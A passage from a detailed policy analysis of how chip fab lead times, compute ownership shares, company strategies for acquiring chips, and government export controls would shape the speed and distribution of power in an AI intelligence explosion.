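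His main reason is that fab engineers learn from real wafers. A change in one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later, some faults appear only at high volume, and sensors miss others. AI could find the cause of a defect much faster, but the fab would still have to run more wafers to test the fix, and each run can take months. New concrete also needs about a month to reach full strength, and machines have to run for weeks or months before some faults show up. He thinks robots would add little because machines already do nearly all the work in an advanced fab except maintenance and repair, and entry-level technicians can train in 8 to 10 weeks. That argument is stronger for running fabs than for building them, given the shortage of construction workers that TSMC's Hou described.

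Coleman also points to the supply of EUV machines, but his post gives ASML's output as about 65 machines per quarter in one place and per year in another. The yearly figure is right. At his price of about $300 million each, 65 machines a quarter would bring in almost $20 billion, while ASML's total sales were a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026). The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because he uses the yearly figure where he discusses the bottleneck.

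He says he would reconsider if AI helped ASML increase its output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML already plans to make about 110 in 2028 without such help. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that customers keep raising their forecasts, which puts pressure on the company to expand further. The 14% baseline may therefore be too low, even before counting any gains from AI.

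A bigger weakness is that the estimate covers two to three years, about as long as a fab takes to build, so even an extremely strong chip production loop would have had almost no effect by then. With a three-year lag, the equation gives an a of about 0.19 for 14% growth. A loop ten times as strong would eventually raise growth to about 60% a year, but for the first three years it would look as weak as Coleman expects.

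Forethought argues for faster growth over a longer period. It expects AI to begin by directing human workers. Their productivity might double, the number of people doing physical work might double, and better organization might add a further factor of three. Together, these changes would increase output roughly tenfold over several years. Robots would then replace human workers, and industry could grow without waiting for more people.

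For the robot stage, Binder's series calculates how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself with present methods, using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. At wartime levels of factory use and with no lags, output would grow at a rate of 0.79 a year, doubling in about ten and a half months. If buildings took two years to come into use, the rate would fall to 0.49 and doubling would take about 17 months.

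Those figures describe an economy made up mostly of construction, machinery and metals, and fabs are slower than most of it. Binder's third part allows 90 days for an advanced wafer to pass through the fab, and more time to get a new fab working properly. It assumes that AI could cut both by a factor of about three, but treats the slow improvement of yields as a physical limit. It also leaves out suppliers' backlogs, because a queue isn't part of the time needed to build something. This is reasonable for an economy that has been growing steadily for a long time, but a chipmaker that suddenly wants EUV machines in 2027 still has to wait in the queue.

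The economy also does not start at full speed. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that today's industry makes too little of the machinery and metal needed to produce more of both. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation about four. His forecast is therefore compatible with Coleman's for the first two or three years. After that, Coleman expects little from robots, while Binder expects them to remove the main limit on growth.

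The physical steps suggest how short the lead time could become. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though a fab has much stricter requirements. By Coleman's figures, setting up an EUV machine in a fab takes three to four months after its assembly. Raising yields would take several wafer runs of about three months each. If a builder matched Tesla's time, had the machines ready and needed only three consecutive runs, the total would be around 18 months, half the usual three years. AI might shorten this further by overlapping steps or testing many fixes in the same run.

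A tenfold cut in fab lead time would leave about 110 days, which is less than Tesla needed and only a few weeks more than a single wafer run. AI could hardly achieve this by managing the present process better. It would need a much faster way to make chips, or buildings and machines that were ready before anyone ordered the fab.

### Which loop speeds up first

Forethought defines a full-stack intelligence explosion as accelerating progress that results from AI improving software, chip technology and chip production together. It thinks this acceleration is very likely to happen eventually, and more likely than a software intelligence explosion. Robots and fabs that can build more robots and fabs would grow exponentially in number even without new ideas, and any improvement in technology would make them grow faster.

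Such an explosion also has more room to grow. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could add about 13 orders of magnitude to effective compute, chip technology about 6, and chip production about 5 using energy available on Earth. The last figure assumes that AI chips take 100 times their present share of electricity and that solar power raises energy use 3,000-fold. These are all rough guesses, and such growth would take many generations of fabs and power plants.

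When the hardware loops start to matter depends on how long takeoff lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that takeoff at full speed would last 1.5 years. It would start with AI that fully automates software engineering and end with AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table below is for a case in which companies order new fabs on the first day of this period and a = 0.693.

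| Fab lead time | First chips from the new fabs | Progress of a 1.5-year takeoff by then | Doubling time of compute in steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (no shortening) | Year 3 | Over for 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.5 years (halved) | Month 18 | Just ending | 1.8 years |
| 0.3 years (cut tenfold) | Month 4 | A fifth of the way | 1.2 years |

If fab lead times don't shorten, software improves first, using chips from existing fabs. AI-designed chips start to add noticeably to the compute stock in the second year or later, and new fabs come last. If software stalled after six months, AI companies would wait another two and a half years for the first new fabs. Meanwhile, existing fabs and better chip designs could still multiply the compute stock several times over.

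If AI halved the lead time, new fabs would open about when better chip designs were spreading, so both hardware loops would speed up together. A tenfold cut could reverse the order, because new fabs making existing designs would deliver chips after four months, before a new design had got through tape-out, testing and correction.

Whether more chips could restart a stalled software loop depends on why it stalled. Suppose that AI does all the research and that r, the return to research effort, is below 1, so that progress slows on a fixed number of chips. If compute grows at rate g_C and software efficiency at rate g_A, the amount of research grows at g_C + g_A. Software efficiency grows r times as fast as that:

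g_A = r(g_C + g_A), so g_A = g_C × r/(1 − r).

With r = 0.8, software efficiency grows four times as fast as compute. Even if compute doubled only every 2.4 years, software efficiency would double about every seven months. This growth would continue for as long as new chips arrived, but it would not accelerate by itself.

The restart would be much weaker if software had stalled for lack of experiments. Extra AI researchers would then add nothing, and research would grow only as fast as compute, so g_A would equal r × g_C. With the same r of 0.8, software efficiency would double about every three years. If the best algorithms were already close to physical limits, more chips would let companies run more AI but would hardly improve the software.

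All of this assumes that lead times reflect roughly what people and present-day AI can do. If software keeps improving for 1.5 years, AI will be better than the best human experts by the time a fab ordered on the first day is half finished. The AI might get that fab working sooner, or find a way to print chips without EUV machines. If it could then build new fabs in 0.3 years, the first of them would deliver chips after 1.8 years, well before the original one. Today's lead times would be a poor guide to anything after the software phase.

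Even very capable AI would have to build its first new kind of fab with the equipment available at the time, and test it on real wafers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines a feedback loop's generation time as the time it takes to go around the loop once, and shows that growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If the first generation of fabs took three years and each later generation took half as long as the last, all the generations together would take six years, and the first would account for half of that. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end once the generation time can't get any shorter.

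The objection is also weakest when lead times matter most. If software progress stalls early, further progress depends much more on new chips, and only the weaker AI that existed at the stall is available to speed up construction. If software instead improves until AI outclasses every expert, that AI may well shorten lead times, but it will have been developed without the new fabs. The first evidence either way would probably come from fabs already being built. TSMC usually needs one to two years to ramp a new fab, and AI that could greatly shorten lead times should be able to shorten that ramp before it completes any fab of its own.

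## Whether a leader could add chips faster than its rivals

During the two to three years before new fabs open, an AI company can add chips faster than the industry as a whole only by taking a larger share of the supply. How much it can gain depends on its starting share, how quickly it can get chips that others would have used, and who can refuse to hand them over.

### Who uses and owns AI compute

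Chips differ in speed, so researchers often count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming chips enter use three months after sale. The company figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the last column divides them by 16 million. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought.

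| Company | Millions of H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together come to 22%, near the low end of the 20% to 30% that Epoch AI gives for them. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

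OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that those four and Meta owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The order has probably changed since. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. That would put Anthropic at roughly 80% of OpenAI's level, though this compares one quarter's spending with a planned average.

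The gap between countries is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. AI compute has grown so fast that these percentages should be close to each country's share of all AI compute now installed. China's figure is less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

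### What a larger share of new chips is worth

Suppose a company holds 20% of a compute stock that doubles every year, and it wins 40% of all new chips.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| The company's stock | 20 | 60 | 140 | 300 |
| The company's share | 20% | 30% | 35% | 37.5% |

Its share approaches 40% but can't pass it. If s is the starting share, w the share of new chips and G the yearly growth of the stock, the share after n years is

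w − (w − s)/Gⁿ.

When the stock grows more slowly, old chips make up most of it for longer. With flat sales and a starting stock of 1.67 times the past year's sales, as in the earlier examples, the same company would reach only 27%, 31% and 33%. A shortage of new chips therefore protects the share of whoever already has a large stock.

If a rival also starts at 20% but wins 20% of new chips, the company has 1.9 times as much compute as this rival after three years of doubling. It will never have more than twice as much, because it wins only twice as many new chips.

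It gets harder every year to keep growing faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two largest users start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it yearly while the world total triples. They would reach about 80% within five years, but only by getting 30% of new chips in the first year, 40% in the second, 53% in the third, 71% in the fourth and 95% in the fifth. Well before the fifth year, they would have to take almost every additional chip from other buyers that also badly wanted it.

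### Ways to take a larger share

| Method | How soon it adds usable compute | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips from customers to research | Days to weeks | Customers with contracts, lenders |
| Renting from cloud companies | Weeks to months | Cloud companies |
| Outbidding others for new chips | About half a year | Nvidia, TSMC, memory makers |
| Prepayment and long contracts | Months for the first chips, a year or more for the rest | Suppliers, lenders |
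| Merging with a rival | Months to more than a year | Competition authorities |
| Designing its own chip | 3–5 years | TSMC, memory makers |
| Government priority order | Weeks for running chips, months for new ones | Courts, foreign governments |

The times for mergers and priority orders are rough judgments because no AI company has yet used either to take many chips from a rival.

A company can move its chips from serving customers to research without a supplier's permission. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so raising research's share to 80% would give its researchers 1.6 times as much. The company would lose revenue just when it has large rental payments to make. Rivals can do the same, so the move speeds up everyone's research unless only one company is willing to give up the income. OpenAI also can't move all the chips that run its models. Microsoft controls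 the ones it uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which Epoch AI estimates could add around 25% to OpenAI's total compute.

Renting is the quickest way to get chips from someone else. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has a quarter of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The chips were already running, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for a fab to make them. If a cloud company has to install the chips first, that adds little time. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, took about three months to install them in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

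But the owner can refuse to rent out its chips, and the deal with xAI is weak evidence of what would happen in a takeoff. In that deal, a competitor rented out its chips because the rent was worth more to it than using them itself. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable, owners with their own AI divisions would have good reason to keep their chips.

Google has the most room to add compute by redirecting chips it already owns. It owned about 4 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and DeepMind probably used slightly under half of them. Taking over the rest would give DeepMind about 2.5 times as much compute. Some of those chips are rented to Anthropic, so taking them back could also weaken a rival. Doing so would break existing contracts, but Google might decide that was worth the penalty.

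Outbidding rivals is of limited help in getting new chips. Cloud and internet companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even this wouldn't buy enough compute to meet demand. TSMC also doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder. Nikkei Asia's *TSMC "not afraid of competition" as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck* reports that at the company's shareholder meeting in June, CEO C.C. Wei promised not to copy the memory makers' sudden price rises of 400%, because customer trust matters more. A supplier that charges less than buyers would pay has to choose among them in some other way, so long relationships and credible forecasts count for more. TSMC's restraint on pricing could change. In Chen (2026), *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, supply chain sources describe the company as increasingly open about its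 bargaining power by October.

Long contracts get a buyer a place in the queue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's five-year lease of more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs as its main example. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. They release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Broadcom, the supplier, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Investors accept 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt, compared with 8.5% on the unguaranteed debt.

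Anthropic announced the wider building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and has since raised nearly $50 billion of debt for it. So a company can order early without being rich, as long as suppliers back it. But the same investors want to finance over 20 gigawatts for several frontier companies, including OpenAI. If every serious competitor can borrow this much, money gives none of them a lasting advantage, and who gets the same chips first depends mostly on the contracts.

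A merger could move more compute in one step than any of these contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 18% of the world total. Competition authorities would probably examine such a deal closely. In September 2020, Nvidia announced that it would buy the chip designer Arm, but it gave up in February 2022 after regulators in several countries objected. A delay that long could outlast a fast takeoff.

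Designing its own chip makes a company less dependent on Nvidia, but the work takes three to five years by Wei's estimates, and the chip still needs HBM, advanced packaging and wafers from TSMC. Google and Amazon designed their own chips long ago. Anthropic gets much of the benefit by renting those chips alongside Nvidia's, so it can draw on three companies' supplies.

Governments could override all of these arrangements. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, US presidents have ordered companies to put government contracts ahead of other customers, as with ventilators in 2020. An order to cloud companies would work fastest, because their chips are already running. An order to Nvidia or to TSMC's Arizona fabs would affect only chips not yet delivered. The US would need the cooperation of Taiwan's government to direct TSMC's fabs there. The leader might not benefit from any of these orders,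 because a government could give the chips to a company it trusted more or keep them for its own projects.

### Musk's plan to build a fab

Elon Musk's companies are trying to avoid competing for TSMC's output by making chips themselves. Terafab, a joint project of SpaceX and Tesla, aims to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power, about 500 times what OpenAI's data centers could draw at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that 70% of the million monthly wafers would be memory, enough to rival Samsung's entire output of ordinary memory.

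The firm commitments are much smaller. In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott announced a $16.8 billion SpaceX chip plant northwest of Houston, with 3,000 jobs (Kite, 2026, *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas*). TSMC has pledged nearly 16 times as much, $265 billion, for Arizona. In a filing with US regulators, SpaceX reported that Intel has been a partner since April and is contributing expertise in chip design, manufacturing and packaging (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*). SpaceX also disclosed in the filing that it and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework and still have to negotiate specific projects, dates and spending.

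In October, Musk told investors that Terafab aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028. Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) quotes him as putting "big error bars" on the date. That would be about two years after Abbott's announcement, the short end of Wei's range for building a fab. Unlike TSMC, which has built many fabs, SpaceX has never built one of this kind.

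The equipment schedule gives more reason for doubt. ASML will reportedly deliver the first EUV machine in mid-2027, and it may then sit idle until an experimental facility is ready (Tom's Hardware, *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*). That leaves little more than a year between the first machine and volume production. In Arizona, TSMC needs longer than that to get from a finished building to volume production, even with a process it already runs in Taiwan. *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that equipment suppliers and analysts have also questioned Terafab's schedule and whether there will be enough demand.

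For comparison, Rapidus will have taken five years from its founding in 2022 to reach mass production if it meets its 2027 target. By July 2026 it had EUV machines running and a 2 nm prototype but no committed volume customer, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). Musk's companies, by contrast, would buy Terafab's chips, but Terafab has yet to show that it can make them. Intel's experience could save Terafab some of the time that Rapidus needed, depending on how much of the work Intel does.

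Musk also said that ASML and other suppliers had brought forward their shipments to Terafab, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. ASML's 2027 output is nearly sold out, so delivering to Terafab earlier means delivering to some other chipmaker later, unless ASML can build more than planned. A company that builds its own fab still has to compete for scarce supply, but for chipmaking machines instead of chips.

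Wei wished Musk "good luck" in June and predicted that Terafab would take quite a long time to materialize. By October, TSMC was discussing a role in it. Chan (2026) reports in *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* that Musk insisted his companies would build and run the fab, with TSMC at most subleasing part of it, while Wei stressed that TSMC must run any plant it joined.

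Whoever runs the fab will probably decide who gets its chips. If TSMC ran it, Musk might get capacity sooner but would give up much of the independence he was building it for. The talks don't show that Wei had changed his mind about Terafab's schedule. TSMC's American customers were asking for more US capacity, and the company was already looking for places outside Arizona, so it could use a site with power and clean rooms whether or not Musk's own process worked.

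Even if Terafab keeps to its schedule, it won't help much with a takeoff that starts before 2028. SpaceX's plan for 13 gigawatts of AI compute by the end of 2027 relies on chips from Nvidia, so until then SpaceX competes with other buyers for the same supply.

### Whether the lag protects leaders or lets rivals catch up

Fab lead times seem to favor companies that ordered early. Their chips keep arriving for a year or two after demand jumps, while a newcomer has to wait or persuade another customer to give up its place in the queue. In 2026, Kim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand, and that OpenAI had been right to spend aggressively.

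Anthropic then roughly doubled its compute spending between the first and second quarters of 2026. It caught up despite the shortage, but the shortage may have made this expensive, since Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual price for Colossus. Anthropic could pay because its revenue had tripled in one quarter. A competitor without popular products would have found it much harder to pay.

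The lag also limits how quickly the leader can add chips. If the frontier companies all have large orders in place and none can quickly add much more, their relative shares of compute stay fairly stable, and the lead depends on software. Software spreads faster than chips because researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, and rivals can study a released model's answers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best models anyone can download had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026.

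Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a compute lead speeds up research. A company with twice its rival's research compute and the same research labor progresses about 1.4 times as fast (2^0.45). If AI does the research, twice the chips also provide twice the labor, so the company progresses twice as fast. After a year, the company would be between four months and a year ahead of a rival that started level and learned nothing from it. A rival that can copy most advances within four months would stay close behind.

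A fast takeoff makes the same delay far more serious. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, a company four months behind lacks progress that used to take more than three years. The leader might use that gap to break into rivals' systems, win over their customers or persuade a government to favor it. The delay could also grow, because a company in the middle of a takeoff has good reason to stop releasing its best models, which would leave rivals less to learn from.

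Evidence from 2026 suggests that long lead times protect the leading companies from newcomers more than they protect the leader from its closest rivals. At least four companies had between 1 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates, and all of them can borrow heavily and rent or buy from several suppliers. China is in a weaker position because it starts with about 10% of compute and its main domestic supplier, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If China won 5% of new chips while the world stock doubled yearly, its share would fall to 7.5% after one year and 5.6% after three. Chinese companies can copy software, but they would have a shrinking share of the world's compute to run it on.

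### How each kind of explosion distributes power

Forethought argues that power would be most concentrated in a software intelligence explosion. It would happen too fast for new chips to matter much, so the owners of existing chips and the best algorithms would control it. It would most likely happen in the US, and if it is large enough, one company could pull far enough ahead to hold most of the power. If progress also needs better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence. Forethought expects power to be spread most widely in a full-stack explosion, which also needs mines, construction and power plants. Countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would play a larger part.

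In the share example, a company that wins 40% of new chips during a 1.5-year takeoff goes from 20% to only 33% of the total stock of chips, which supports the first part of this argument. Its starting share and the chips it can rent or move to research matter more than its orders for new chips.

Chip owners fall into two groups with different interests, though. Google has leading algorithms as well as chips, while other cloud companies rent compute to developers with leading algorithms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A cloud company could limit what these developers do or demand a large share of the gains. Separate ownership would therefore spread power somewhat even in a software explosion, if cloud companies noticed what was happening and acted within months.

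A full-stack explosion is less certain to spread power. A supplier has influence only if it is hard to replace, as ASML is, and builders and mines usually have competitors. Also, if a large software explosion comes first, one company may already have far better AI than anyone else when the industrial expansion begins. Other countries would still own the factories and mines, but they might depend on that company's AI to run them competitively. Power is more likely to spread if software progress stalls early, while several companies still have similarly capable AI and all of them need more chips.

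## Which parts of the chip supply chain governments can control, and how quickly control takes effect

A government that wants to influence who builds powerful AI could try to regulate researchers, algorithms, data or chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are the most practical choice. Large numbers of AI chips are detectable because they sit in data centers the size of several football fields that draw as much power as a town. They are excludable because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, while a published algorithm is easy to copy. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed but has no such measure of a research team's talent. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply, and rivals can't enter the market quickly.

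Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium, which governments track because it is easier to control than the knowledge of how to use it. The comparison has limits, because a satellite image of a data center doesn't show what the chips are computing, and most large data centers run ordinary software. Running a finished model on a small scale also takes so few chips that nobody could police all of it.

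*Slowing Moore's Law*, an earlier essay by the writer Gwern, proposed fabs as a point of control and argued that regulating them globally could delay brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. Twenty manufacturers could make chips with the old 130 nm process, but only five could at 22 or 20 nm. Gwern argued that even if regulation drove production into many small fabs, the lost economies of scale would make chips much more expensive, which would itself slow progress. The supply of the most advanced chips has stayed concentrated since then, which supports this argument. But controls on fabs can't slow an AI company quickly, because the chips it already has keep working.

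### How soon each control affects AI

A restriction on machines, memory or chips stops only goods that haven't been delivered yet, so it takes longer to affect AI the more steps remain between those goods and a working data center.

| Control point | Main suppliers | Governments with legal power | Time until new AI models suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV and other chipmaking machines | ASML, Japanese and US toolmakers | Netherlands, Japan, US | About 5 years |
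| Servicing of machines | The same companies | The same governments | 1–4 years |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, US | 1.5–3 years |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea, US | 1.5–3 years |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and other designers | US | 1–2 years |
| Data centers and cloud access | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | The host country, US | Days to months |

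The times for servicing, HBM, wafers and cloud access are rough judgments based on the production steps described earlier.

A company typically needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install finished chips, then 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. A ban on these chips would therefore begin to hold back new models after one to two years. It would sooner limit how many people could use existing models, because a company can run those as soon as the chips are installed.

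Restricting wafers or HBM takes somewhat longer to have an effect, since chips already in production can still be finished. Buyers who expect the restriction can also stockpile. Storing HBM is easier than replacing machines, so a long public debate before an HBM ban weakens the ban.

Controls on chipmaking machines take the longest to affect AI. A fab needs one to two years to make full use of new machines, and the chips must then be packaged, installed and used to train models. China's leading foundry, SMIC, has had to do without EUV machines since 2019, and the lack of them was clearly limiting its production by about 2023. Adding one to two years for the shortage to affect AI models gives a total delay of roughly five years.

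Restricting servicing is the only equipment control that affects fabs already running. Chipmaking machines need spare parts, software and specialist repairs. How quickly output would fall without them depends on how many parts a fab has in stock and how much its own engineers can fix.

Controls also differ in how much they take away. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips has been doubling every year, so the stock is twice the past year's deliveries. Time in the table starts when the restriction reaches the country's data centers.

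| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| No new machines, fabs keep output constant | 1.5× | 2× | 2.5× |
| No new chips at all | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Even a perfectly enforced ban on chip exports to a country would leave it with the chips it already has. Only cutting off rented compute or shutting down data centers directly would reduce the compute already in use.

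The same delays apply when a government lifts a restriction. If it allowed exports of chipmaking machines again as part of a deal, the buyer would wait years for the benefit, and the seller could not undo the sale if the deal collapsed. Renting out compute is much easier to reverse, because the cloud company keeps the chips and can lock out a customer within minutes. A government that wants bargaining power therefore has good reason to prefer rentals to sales.

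### Legal power over foreign companies

The US has the widest legal reach. Under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, it claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology, or with equipment that depends on it, including TSMC's wafers in Taiwan. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines containing any US-origin chip. Chips made on US machines count as US-origin, so practically every chip in the world qualifies, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

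The same survey found no meaningful equivalent among US allies, though most can require licenses for particular goods. The Netherlands did this for chipmaking machines in June 2023, using an article of EU law that lets member states act for public security. Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licenses for 23 types of equipment. Allies therefore have enough legal power to control the most important machines, and whether they use it depends mainly on their willingness.

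Getting all the exporting countries to act together would be slower. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which they coordinate controls on goods with military uses, needs the consent of every member, including Russia. Its founding document also rules out measures against a particular country. CSIS estimates that adding an item to the Arrangement's control list can take up to three years, even in favorable circumstances.

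In December 2026, Congress was considering a faster method, the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to China. These machines print chip patterns with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. They are less advanced than EUV machines but are the best China can still buy. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports that the bill also covers support for machines already delivered and gives allies 150 days to align their controls.

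The Dutch government considers the MATCH Act an unacceptable use of US law outside the US, and EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič wants allies to negotiate controls rather than have them imposed, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. That is nearly all of ASML's annual sales in China, so it is best read as an upper limit. JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimates that ASML would lose about 10% of its revenue in 2028.

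The US could probably force ASML to comply, since ASML's machines contain US technology. But the US also needs Dutch officials to check shipments and Dutch engineers to stop servicing machines, and both are likely to be less thorough if the Netherlands is acting against its will.

### Export rules for China in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the US Commerce Department's controls on AI chips. Exporters already needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The newest rule, which took effect on November 19, also requires a license for chips going to data centers abroad that give such companies access to a significant amount of compute. Officials decide on applications case by case.

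"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for training, that many chips would need over ten years to perform 10^26 operations. To finish in three months, a company would need to rent from more than 40 data centers, each just under the limit. The rule makes this hard too, because it counts data centers that are networked to work together as one.

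The rules for the whole supply chain looked like this:

| Item | Rule for China |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | US license required |
| Nvidia's H200, an older AI chip | US controls relaxed by April 2026, with a 25% tariff |
| Rented AI chips outside China | US license required above the limit since November 2026 |
| Chips that foundries make for Chinese designers | Foundry must presume that advanced chips are restricted; fewer ways to show otherwise since November 2026 |
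| HBM | US restrictions since December 2024 |
| EUV machines | Not available to China since 2019 |
| Other advanced machines | US, Dutch and Japanese licenses required for many types; China can still buy some immersion DUV machines |
| Help with making advanced chips in China | License required for US citizens and companies since October 2022 |

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the source for the H200 entry, describes recent US policy as erratic. The administration relaxed controls on some chips while Congress was trying to tighten them. This inconsistency makes it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan their own policies, and gives them less reason to accept losses for the sake of US controls.

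The November rule also requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk that chips will be passed on. Companies based in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The limit on rented compute doesn't cover recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media. That exception may be hard to enforce, since a data center can use the same chips to train other models.

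### How well the rules work in practice

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the US Senate on December 3, 2026. In answer to the chairman, he said he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

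Huang had a strong incentive to play down smuggling, so his admission is good evidence that it happens, but it doesn't show how much. The hearings did not establish how many chips were diverted. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls that number the most important thing they should have established. Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 has a wide range but is still among the best available.

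The main weakness is that regulators see only the sale, and buyers can transfer the chips or rent them out afterward. Companies can hide their owners, and chip suppliers, which earn money from each sale, do much of the checking. McGuire also points out that US rules don't stop Chinese firms from buying AI chips inside the US.

Export controls can have a large effect even when some chips are smuggled. China received only about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022, including smuggled chips. Some of the gap with the US would exist anyway, because American companies spend far more on AI, but the controls also force smugglers to find sellers, pay more and do without normal support.

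### Governments have lead times too

Officials need time to notice a gap, agree on a rule and put it into practice. In recent examples, this took anywhere from days to more than four years.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| November 2026 rule, from public filing to taking effect | 3 days |
| Extra time for data centers already serving Chinese companies | 90 days |
| MATCH Act, time for allies to align | 150 days after it becomes law |
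| Restricting the slightly slower chips that Nvidia designed for China after the first controls | 12 months |
| Chip Security Act, from introduction to December 2026 | 19 months, still not law |
| New item on the Wassenaar list | Up to 3 years |
| Extending the October 2022 chip controls to rented compute | 49 months |

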